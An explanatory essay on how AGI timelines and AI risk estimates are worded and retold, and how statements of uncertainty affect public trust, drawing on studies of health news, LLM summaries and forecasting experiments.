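# How public forecasts and warnings about AI are communicated, and how credible they are found

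## What a forecast states and what an audience hears

Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters make public forecasts about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, by when, and with what harm. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Some are warnings that such systems could kill or disempower humanity. People in the field call their own probability of that outcome p(doom), though they define it in different ways. The public encounters these forecasts in scenarios such as *AI 2027*, books such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, surveys, interviews and posts.

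Most people who make forecasts about AI have a range of possible outcomes in mind, but their audience often gets a single year, a single percentage, or a sentence with no number. Psychologists and statisticians have studied the same gap in medicine, weather, climate science and military intelligence, and most of the useful distinctions come from that research.

### The parts of a forecast

An economist might say, "I think there is a 20 percent chance that AI will be doing all the work of a software engineer by the end of 2027, provided no government halts the training of new models." This forecast gives an event, a probability, a time window, a condition and the person making the judgement. If a forecast leaves out any of these, listeners will fill it in themselves.

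Audiences can misread a forecast by overlooking which event it refers to. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, published by Forethought, collects several forecasts. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI gave 2045 as his median, or even-odds date, for the full automation of remote work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does. Ord's own date was 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if its goals conflicted with ours). A journalist could present these dates as three answers to one question, but they differ partly because each man was forecasting a different event.

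A probability means little without its time window and any conditions attached to it. A steady risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 10 percent over ten years and about 40 percent over fifty. Someone might think superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving by some date, and a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. That person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence by that date is 10 percent, but it will sound like 50 percent if the condition is left out.

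A probability can mislead when it is unclear whose judgement it is. Barack Obama, describing the intelligence about Osama bin Laden's hideout, said that some officers put the chance that bin Laden was there at 30 or 40 percent and others at 80 or 90, and that he told them it was basically 50–50. A report of "a 50 percent chance" would accurately convey Obama's summary but not the view of either group. Forecasters' own estimates can also differ from their models' output. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, put his personal median for fully automated coding about a year and a half later than his model did, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

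### One belief, two dates

Suppose a forecaster holds the following view of when AGI will arrive. The numbers are invented.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027 here, as long as the last 47 percent is spread thinly over many years and "never". The median, the point at which the running total of probability reaches 50 percent, falls during 2030. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 20 percent, or odds of four to one against.

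"She predicts 2027" and "she expects it around 2030" therefore both describe the same belief. Anyone who heard the first sentence in spring and the second in autumn would conclude that she had pushed her forecast back three years, although she had changed nothing. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, accused several newspapers in January 2026 of a comparison of this kind, an old mode against a new median. (The year in that title was, as Lifland put it in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), close to the modal year for the team.)

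*What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the average arrival date is infinite or undefined if "never" has any probability at all. Forecasters can average only over the cases in which AGI does arrive, and a casual "two-year timeline" also leaves out that condition.

Real distributions have the same lopsided shape. In the version that Ord discusses, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, had 2028 as the mode, or most likely year, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The mode also depends on the time periods used. Kokotajlo's most likely calendar year fell within the current US presidential term, but when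 Ord regrouped the same distribution by term, the next term was more likely, at 35 percent to 28 percent.

Ord thinks that almost everyone would hear "four years" as roughly three to five, and that most people take a named year as the date after which they may complain. In his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he preferred "We don't know" as the best short summary, which is honest but leaves out a lot of information. When Ord posted *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one reader replied that most people he knew already found "it could well be between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Another suggested giving the median and the two quartiles, but the first reader doubted that his friends would understand them.

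### Doubt about the event, doubt about the evidence

A forecaster can also be unsure about the quality of the evidence behind a forecast. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review of research across several fields, calls this indirect uncertainty and separates it from direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself. Its clearest example is a criminal trial in which an expert may testify that a DNA profile has a one in ten million chance of matching a random person. That figure does not account for the possibility that the laboratory contaminated the sample.

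The review deals mainly with present and past facts, but the distinction also applies to forecasts. An insurer who gives a 10 percent chance of flooding may base it on a century of river levels. A researcher who gives a 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI has no earlier cases to count, and relies on argument, analogy and judgement. The two figures look identical in print. If a speaker adds "but the evidence here is thin", a listener could easily mistake this for a lower estimate.

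### Words in place of numbers

Speakers often use words instead of numbers to avoid false precision, but people can understand the same words to mean very different probabilities. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an analyst at the CIA, wrote of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia. The BBC's *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026) reports that when a committee chairman asked Kent what he had meant, Kent said about 65 percent, but the chairman had assumed something much lower. Kent then found that his own team, who had written such reports together, had very different numbers in mind. He later proposed a fixed scale, reproduced in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), on which "probable" meant about 75 percent.

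The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski has since collected far more data. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes his online quiz, in which more than 5,000 people put numbers to 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. For "unlikely", the median was 20 percent, and the middle 80 percent of answers ran from 5 to 30. For "could happen", the median was 40 and the same range ran from 15 to 60. Answers for "realistic possibility" varied most, from 25 to 80, although British intelligence analysts officially use it for 40 to 50 percent. The participants chose to take the quiz and were mostly well-educated native English speakers, so newspaper readers' answers may well vary more.

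Experts also differ in how they interpret probability words. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because a 10 percent chance of an avalanche already counts as high. Some people probably reason the same way about extinction.

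Official definitions of probability words are of limited help. NATO defines "likely" as 60 to 90 percent, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as 66 to 100. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the probabilities readers assigned to such words matched the climate panel's definitions poorly, and only slightly better when researchers gave them the conversion table.

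Phrases that express probability also draw attention either to the chance that something will happen or to the chance that it won't. Karl Halvor Teigen's review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment about a patient, Marianne, who is considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants advised her to try it when told there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". Yet people took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30 to 35 percent.

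Giving a probability as a lower or upper bound also affects whether people think of reasons for or against the outcome. Participants who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt. Those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow, though a 40% chance fits both descriptions. Similarly, "a more than 10 percent risk" and "probably not" can describe the same belief about a catastrophe, but the first leads an audience to think about why it might happen and the second about why it might not.

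"Could" warrants particular caution because it is so common in headlines. Researchers showed people test results in which batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People chose 1.5 hours for how long a battery *will* last and 3.5 for how long it *can* last, even when very few batteries had lasted that long. Speakers use "can" and "could" for the most extreme outcome they consider possible. But when the quiz-takers were asked for a number, they put "could happen" at 40 percent. If the invented forecaster, who believes the chance is 20 percent, says that AGI "could" arrive in 2027, a typical quiz-taker would think she means 40 percent.

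Ord's suggested wording for policy-makers was that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This keeps the spread, so it is better than giving a single year. But Teigen's review lists "it cannot be ruled out" among the phrases too indeterminate to be useful. Adding a percentage beside each date would easily fix this.

### Confidence, calibration and credibility

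A speaker can have confidence, calibration or perceived credibility without the other two. Confidence is how strongly the speaker commits to a claim. Calibration is how closely the speaker's stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and measuring it takes many forecasts. Perceived credibility is how accurate, competent and honest the audience thinks the speaker is.

People tend to see speakers who use high probabilities and firm words as experts, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. According to Teigen, the effect backfires when the audience can see how accurate the speaker has been. Audiences mostly can't check this for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the events lie years ahead and happen once or never. Experimenters have separately tested whether giving an honest range reduces trust in a speaker.

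A single outcome reveals little about whether a probability forecast was right. Suppose Anna gives a 10 percent chance of a major AI accident next year and Ben gives 1 percent. If there is no accident, the result favours Ben by only 1.1 to 1, because he thought that outcome 99 percent likely and Anna thought it 90 percent likely. An accident would favour Anna by 10 to 1, which is substantial, but it wouldn't show that 10 percent was right, and a colleague who had said 30 percent would have looked better than either. Testing Anna's accuracy requires a long series of forecasts. If she makes a hundred separate forecasts at 10 percent, about ten of the events should occur, and thirty would show that her forecasts were much too low. There is no such series for human extinction, and if it happened nobody would be left to check the forecasts.

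The forecast "AGI will arrive in 2027" is wrong if the year ends without AGI, but neither outcome alone can disprove a forecast of "20 percent by the end of 2027". Critics sometimes call probabilistic forecasts evasive. That criticism is fair when forecasters never give a number or keep no record of the numbers they give, but a forecaster who publishes many dated probabilities can eventually be shown to be inaccurate.

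### From author to retelling

A forecast can change each time someone passes it on. In the invented example, the author publishes the whole distribution. Her institute's press office, or her own post announcing the work, leads with the most striking row, 2027. An interviewer asks which year she would pick if she had to, and she answers, perhaps adding that she is very unsure. A headline has room only for the year and "could". Someone cuts a twenty-second clip that begins after the interviewer's "if you had to". A viewer then tells a friend that scientists say AGI is coming in 2027. By then the probability, the condition, her name and the 47 percent for later or never are all missing, though nobody has told an outright lie, except arguably the viewer.

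Van der Bles and colleagues rank nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty by precision, and their ranking can be used to measure how much of a forecast's stated uncertainty is lost in retelling. It starts with a full probability distribution and moves through ranges, defined categories and loose words. The eighth level is a statement that doesn't mention uncertainty, and the ninth is one that denies there is any. The invented forecast went from the first level to the eighth. The loss can also begin with the author, if she drops her own hedges on stage, and a careful interviewer can restore some of what a press release left out.

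The same review describes a case in which the fall had grave consequences. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, based partly on assessments by its Joint Intelligence Committee. The non-public assessments warned how limited the intelligence was, but the dossier omitted these warnings or left them unclear. In the United States a month earlier, Vice President Dick Cheney had told a veterans' convention that there was "no doubt" Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion the search team found no active weapons of mass destruction. The Butler Review, the official British inquiry of 2004, found no deliberate distortion in the dossier. It did note that the committee had wanted to assess the evidence dispassionately, while the government had wanted a document to argue for its policy.

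## Studies of how caution is lost between research and news

The Iraq dossier is a single case, so it can't show at which step caution usually disappears. To find that out, researchers need many claims that they can follow in writing from one step to the next. Health research provides these because scientists publish a paper, their university's press office issues a release about it, and newspapers write stories from the release. Researchers can then compare the three texts to see where a claim became stronger. Much of the measurement of lost hedges therefore comes from health news, and applying it to AI forecasts requires some inference.

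### Papers, press releases and news stories

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected the 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published studies, along with the papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a release or a story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

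The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration. They graded advice on four levels, from none to direct advice to the reader. For studies that had found only a correlation, they graded the main claim on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks low, "might increase cancer risk" ranks higher, and "increases cancer risk" is at the top. For research on animals, cells or simulations, they checked whether the text presented the results as applying to people.

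| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that went beyond the paper | News stories that did so after such a release | News stories that did so after other releases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animals or cells to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

Exaggeration was about nine times as likely after an exaggerated release as after any other (86 percent against 10 percent). The odds ratio of 56 in the last column is larger because it compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of exaggeration were about six to one after an exaggerated release and about one to nine after any other. The odds ratio is imprecise because it rests on 115 stories, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 15 to 211.

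The pattern is strong, but it is a correlation. If a laboratory slows memory loss in mice, the press officer and the journalist may each think of human patients and exaggerate in the same way, even if the journalist never opened the release. Sumner and colleagues raise this possibility but still think that releases are the main source of exaggeration, because other research shows that science journalists rely heavily on them and because the quotes and facts in their own sample supported the same conclusion. They did not judge whether the stronger claims were justified. Some papers may be too cautious, in which case a firmer release is an improvement.

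If releases are the source, scientists bear much of the responsibility, because they usually help draft a release and approve it before it goes out. In a preliminary survey by the same team, a surprising number of scientists were willing to call their own releases exaggerated.

Exaggerated press releases were not clearly more likely to make the news, either. Releases with exaggerated advice made the news 59 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the rest. The gap was also about seven points for the other two kinds of exaggeration, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. These results do not prove that exaggeration has no effect, since all three gaps favored exaggerated releases and the samples were too small to exclude a gain of 20 points.

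### A trial with altered releases

Random assignment can show whether news stories copy their claims from press releases or match them by coincidence. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which sent the researchers 312 releases on health research just before publication. For some releases, the researchers suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, with "may" or "linked" for a correlation and a plain "increases" for an experiment. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on what the study could establish, for example that an observational study can't show that wine causes cancer. Some releases got both changes, and the control group got only a neutral synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The offices could refuse any suggestion. The researchers who coded the 2,257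 resulting news stories did not know which changes each release had received.

Headlines matched the evidence slightly more often when the team had tried to align the release with it (56 percent of stories) than when it had not (52 percent). For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62 and 60 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, 55 percent of releases made the news. Given the margin of error, the odds of coverage could be about 30 percent lower or higher for the aligned releases, so a large loss of coverage from caution is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

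One reason for such small effects is that the press offices had already become more careful. Among releases about observational studies, 82 percent had a cautious main claim without the intervention and 91 percent had one with it, so the two groups in the trial barely differed. A similar change may have happened elsewhere. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported a fall in overstatement after the 2014 study came out, though other things may have caused it.

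Adams and colleagues then ignored the randomisation and compared releases by their final content. News headlines matched the evidence 60 percent of the time when the release headline did, and 32 percent of the time otherwise. This comparison has the same weakness as the 2014 study, because press offices that write careful headlines may also pick studies that are easier to report carefully.

The results for explicit caveats are more useful to forecasters. When a press release included a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, 20 percent of the news stories did too. When the release had none, fewer than 1 percent of stories included one. Stories kept caution more often when it was part of the main claim. For observational studies, 64 percent of stories made a cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34 percent when it didn't.

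A hedge probably survives most often when it is in the same sentence as the claim, because an editor then has to remove it deliberately. News stories should keep the odds more often when a forecast reads "a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027" than when it reads "AGI in 2027" and gives the odds three paragraphs later. This trial did not test that on forecasts, but I expect the same editing habits to apply.

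### Whether journalists always overstate

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found that scientific findings sounded less certain on average in news stories than in paper abstracts, contrary to the usual account that journalists remove scientists' hedges. Trained annotators rated how certain findings from abstracts and news stories sounded, on a six-point scale, and the researchers then trained a language model to predict such ratings. They applied it to 6,586 findings that appeared both in a paper's abstract and in an American news story about the paper. The difference remained after they controlled for the field, the journal and how easy the text was to read.

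Counting words like "may" would have been an unreliable way to measure certainty, because the number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately with how certain it sounded (r = 0.55). For example, the sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses uncertainty but contains no word from the standard list of hedges.

The researchers also distinguished between kinds of uncertainty. Journalists were vaguer about numbers, perhaps because they write "roughly" where the abstract gives an exact figure. But they were more likely to drop phrases in which scientists expressed their own doubt, such as "we suspect". This second habit matters more for AI forecasts, because "we suspect" marks a claim as somebody's judgement, and a forecast of human extinction is entirely a judgement. A newspaper that drops such phrases could present one person's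 opinion as a finding, even if it reports the numbers carefully.

This result is compatible with the one from 2014. Sumner and colleagues graded causal claims in the headline and first two sentences, while Pei and Jurgens took sentences from anywhere in the story that contained a verb such as "find" or "conclude". A story can open with "wine causes cancer" and qualify the claim in the fifth paragraph. Pei and Jurgens also matched findings by shared words, so their method would tend to miss the stories that reworded a finding most freely, and those may include the worst exaggerations.

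### Summaries written by language models

Many readers now learn about a paper from a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading journals. They checked whether each summary turned a result about particular patients into a statement about a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation.

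One trial concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarized dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts compare as follows.

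| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Most of the models overgeneralised more when asked to be accurate. The headline result, that three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, is the difference between their rates in this table and the 20 percent rate in the originals. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, though the rate for Claude 3.7 was twice as high, and a larger sample might have shown whether that difference was real.

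Peters and Chin-Yee also compared full-article summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times higher odds of containing a broad conclusion. The experts were writing for other experts, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot is less careful than a newspaper or a press office.

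Utrecht University's press release for this study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, went a little beyond the paper. It reported that chatbots produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases. The researchers measured whether a summary was broader than its original, and expressly did not judge whether the broader claim was warranted. The 73 percent figure came from one model with one prompt. The paper itself, however, sometimes describes broader wording as a loss of accuracy.

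All ten models are now old. A 2026 follow-up, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues' *Generics in science communication*, examined how people and two later models respond to different wordings, though it did not repeat the earlier test. The researchers showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each worded as a bare statement, in the past tense or with a hedge, and put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Asked how best to report a typical result, 64 percent of the people chose "this study suggests" and only 6 percent chose the bare statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement in 52 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek's answers mostly matched the people's. ChatGPT-5's preference may not carry over to the summaries it writes, but it gives little reason to assume that the problem has been fixed in newer models.

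In the same study, laypeople took unqualified statements to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Specialists may therefore leave out a qualification because their colleagues would assume it. An AI forecaster whose colleagues know that "2027" means the most likely year could make the same mistake by saying only "2027" to a wider audience.

AI researchers' own papers may also be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of papers for testing automatic summaries, compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging language fell by 22.8 percent, while assertive language stayed stable. The timing is consistent with models removing hedges when researchers use them to edit, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that this caused the drop. A count of hedges also captures only part of how certain a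 text sounds.

### What carries over to AI interviews

None of these studies covered interviews or forecasts of AI catastrophe, so their percentages don't measure how often podcasts or headlines distort such forecasts. Health claims also take a different route to the news, through peer review and a press office, while an AI forecaster may write the report, write the post announcing it and answer questions about it on air. The 2014 study gives a reason to compare the forecaster's own announcement with the report before blaming a journalist.

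The scales that researchers used for health news measure how strong a claim is, so they would also miss some of the most common errors with forecasts. The AI Futures Project complained that coverage of *AI 2027* compared an old mode with a new median, but neither date is a stronger claim than the other. Likewise, the altered time window in retellings of the "more than 10%" extinction estimate of September 2026 does not make the claim stronger.

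A forecast also lacks the fixed baseline that a published paper provides, because a forecaster can change her mind between the report and the interview. If she sounds surer in the interview, she may have dropped a hedge or seen new evidence. Researchers can tell which only from a dated record of her estimates.

### Which experts get heard

News coverage can quote researchers accurately and still understate their field's doubt, if it quotes only the most confident ones. Suppose ten researchers disagree about when AGI will arrive, and a producer invites the two who are most certain. Viewers will hear much less doubt than exists among the ten.

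The best-known evidence on this comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, he asked experts to predict political and economic events. Collins, in a piece with the same title, explains that the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Tetlock gathered answers to 82,361 questions.

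Louis Menand's review *Everybody's an Expert* quotes a finding from Philip Tetlock's book that experts whom the media sought out were more overconfident than less prominent colleagues. Tetlock wrote in *the problem with punditry*, in The Jerusalem Post, that his results favoured the sceptics, who suspect that more famous experts are less accurate in the long run.

Tetlock partly blamed the media. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that experts who want attention should be strident and claim to know more than they do. Cook adds in a blog post on the book that experts who expect things to continue as they are are unlikely to appear in the press at all. Either mechanism would produce the correlation Tetlock found, and so would fame making experts overconfident. The correlation doesn't show which of these is at work.

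It also describes an average over people who forecast elections and growth rates, where the outcomes were known within a few years and he could score each expert many times. It can't show that a particular AI researcher is wrong because she is often on television. Producers may have invited her for her scientific record. And if they do prefer certainty, that doesn't necessarily favour warnings. A guest who is sure the danger is nonsense suits a short debate as well as one who is sure of disaster, and both suit it better than someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks the evidence is thin.

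## Experiments on whether stating uncertainty costs trust

Producers may well prefer confident guests, but that doesn't show that audiences trust them more. Many scientists assume that stating uncertainty reduces trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, quote a report in which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warn that people generally dislike uncertainty and may blame it on poor science. A forecaster who believes this has a reason to say "2027" without mentioning the other years she thinks possible. Psychologists have tested the belief by showing people the same claim with and without its uncertainty, and asking how much they trust the claim and the people behind it.

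### Ranges around official statistics

Van der Bles and colleagues ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Those in the unemployment group read that, according to an official report, an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some read only this, while others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a warning that "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

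Everyone then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how reliable and trustworthy the number was, and how trustworthy they thought the report's writers were.

Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 among people who saw only the figure, 4.31 among those who also saw the range and 3.51 among those who read the vague sentence. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 in the same groups. The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, while the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by one point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

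When the researchers pooled the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number, but only slightly. This is reasonable, since someone who assumed that the government had counted the unemployed has good grounds to rely on the figure a little less after learning that it was an estimate. Forecasters have more to fear from people losing trust in them than in a number, and the researchers detected no loss of that kind. The range never raised trust either, so the experiments don't support the hope that being candid will win an audience over.

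Trust depended on how the range was written. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news-style article in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000. They trusted the numbers about as much when "range between 17,000 and 215,000" followed that figure as when it appeared alone. But trust fell by roughly half a point when the article gave the range without the 116,000, or wrote it as "±99,000". A forecaster who gives her median along with her range will therefore probably lose less trust than one who says only "between 2027 and 2050".

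Adding the word "estimated" didn't change how much readers trusted the number or how certain they thought it was. A speaker who says "an estimated 10 percent" may think she has hedged, but her listeners probably won't notice.

The fourth experiment dealt with a much more divisive subject, migration from the European Union, and involved 1,050 adults chosen to match the British population. People who disliked immigration had less trust in the figures and the civil servants responsible for them, but stating the uncertainty changed their trust no more than it changed anyone else's.

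The BBC experiment was the most realistic. On 15 October 2019, visitors to the BBC website saw one of three versions, chosen at random, of a live article about British unemployment. The article reported that the rate had risen to either "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range perceived the figure as less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. However, the respondents had chosen to click through to a survey. About three quarters were men, and about three quarters had a degree. On average they rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at more than 5 out of 7, so a more suspicious audience might react worse.

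### Pandemic figures and short-term forecasts

In spring 2020, the same research group repeated the test with a frightening subject, COVID-19. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries in Europe, Asia, the Americas and Australia. All of them read that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. Some also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and others saw a vague sentence like the one in the British experiments.

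The table compares the two projects. Each figure is the average trust of people who read a statement of uncertainty minus that of people who read none, divided by the typical spread of answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Statement added | Trust in | Four British experiments | 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | the number | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Range | the source | no significant change | no significant change |
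| Vague sentence | the number | −0.55 | −0.18 |
| Vague sentence | the source | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The vague sentence lowered trust less internationally than in Britain alone. It clearly lowered trust in the number in only four countries (China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States). In South Korea, people trusted the number less when it came with the range than when it came with the vague sentence. The loss of trust in the source was so small that it showed up only when Kerr and colleagues combined the data from all the countries. Most earlier experiments used British or American participants, so some of the standard advice against vague wording may not hold elsewhere.

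These figures were about the present, whereas AI warnings are about the future. Kerr and colleagues also report two British experiments that compared figures about the present with forecasts. In one, from May 2020, 2,309 people read either how many people had died of COVID-19 per day in the past week (about 555) or how many would probably die per day in the coming week (about 591). The forecast's range was 371 to 1,081, far wider than the past week's 439 to 698. Neither range lowered trust in the number or in the people who produced it.

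Kerr and colleagues ran the other experiment in June 2019, before the pandemic. Its 2,250 participants read about the present or about years well ahead, for example that India's tigers could fall to 2,226 by 2025, "minimum 1,945 to maximum 2,491". Again, giving a range did not lower trust. Vague wording lowered trust in the forecasts of tiger numbers and unemployment but not significantly in the forecast of global temperature, and it lowered trust in the source only for the unemployment forecast. The researchers suggest that people may forgive a blunt admission of uncertainty on subjects they already consider uncertain. If so, an AI forecaster could admit that the date is unclear without losing much trust, though her audience wouldn't learn much from the forecast.

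Kerr and colleagues cite a less favourable result for ranges from a 2020 study by Kreps and Kriner, in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a fairly wide range trusted scientists in general less than people who saw a single number. The width of the range is one possible reason. Van der Bles and colleagues found little difference when they halved or doubled the width of their original range, but few readers can judge whether a spread of 142,000 unemployed people is large. Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval for AGI, from 2027 to some point after 2050, is plainly wide, so the Kreps and Kriner result may be the better guide to how people respond to forecasts of AI dates.

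### An uncertain estimate and an uncertain adviser

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons asked whether people object to uncertain advice or only to advisers who seem unsure of themselves. Their article *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games. Participants earned more if they predicted correctly. Before each prediction, they received advice from a different adviser. The advice was always good because the researchers took it from betting markets.

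Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes how researchers varied the certainty of the advice and how sure the adviser sounded. Participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), reproduces the results for individual wordings.

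| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a plain "The Chicago Cubs will win the game" |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" | Better |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Better |
| "I am very confident that…" | Better |
| "I am X% confident that…" | About the same |
| "…will probably win the game" | Worse |
| "I am not sure but…" | Worse |

Participants rated advice that gave a 57 percent chance above a flat prediction, even though 57 percent is barely better than a coin toss. The phrase "I am not sure but…" lowered the ratings, though it may reflect the same amount of doubt.

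The preference held when participants had to choose between two advisers, one who gave an approximate chance and one who made a flat prediction. When the adviser who gave the chance came second, 82 percent chose that adviser, and 84 percent did when the order was reversed. Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than definite advice when they made their own predictions.

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found much the same for numerical estimates. Participants chose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, they chose the adviser's more often when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference was not always significant.

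The exception for "probably" makes it hard to state a simple rule, because participants did not mind "more likely to win", which means nearly the same thing. Whatever explains it, the exception gives forecasters another reason to use percentages, since readers also disagree widely about what probability words mean.

### Where confidence does pay

Older experiments seem to contradict these results. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

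In two of the experiments, students thought the more confident adviser knew more. In the third, the advisers' confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought each had made. If a stock goes up, an adviser who gave it a 60 percent chance of rising and one who gave it 90 percent were both correct, in that both put the chance above even, but the second call seems more impressive. Price and Stone attributed the students' preference for the more confident adviser to the confidence heuristic.

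The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave probabilities, and the students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction, and people preferred the probability. The same listener could prefer "90 percent" to "60 percent" and also prefer "60 percent" to "it will happen".

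If the same habit applies to AI, a speaker who puts p(doom) at 95 percent or 1 percent will seem better informed than one who says 40 percent, even if all three have seen the same evidence. Giving a number would still keep the third speaker from sounding clueless.

The heuristic probably doesn't apply equally to everyone. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt. The arrival of superintelligence is very uncertain, so a speaker who sounds certain about it may impress some of her audience but put off others.

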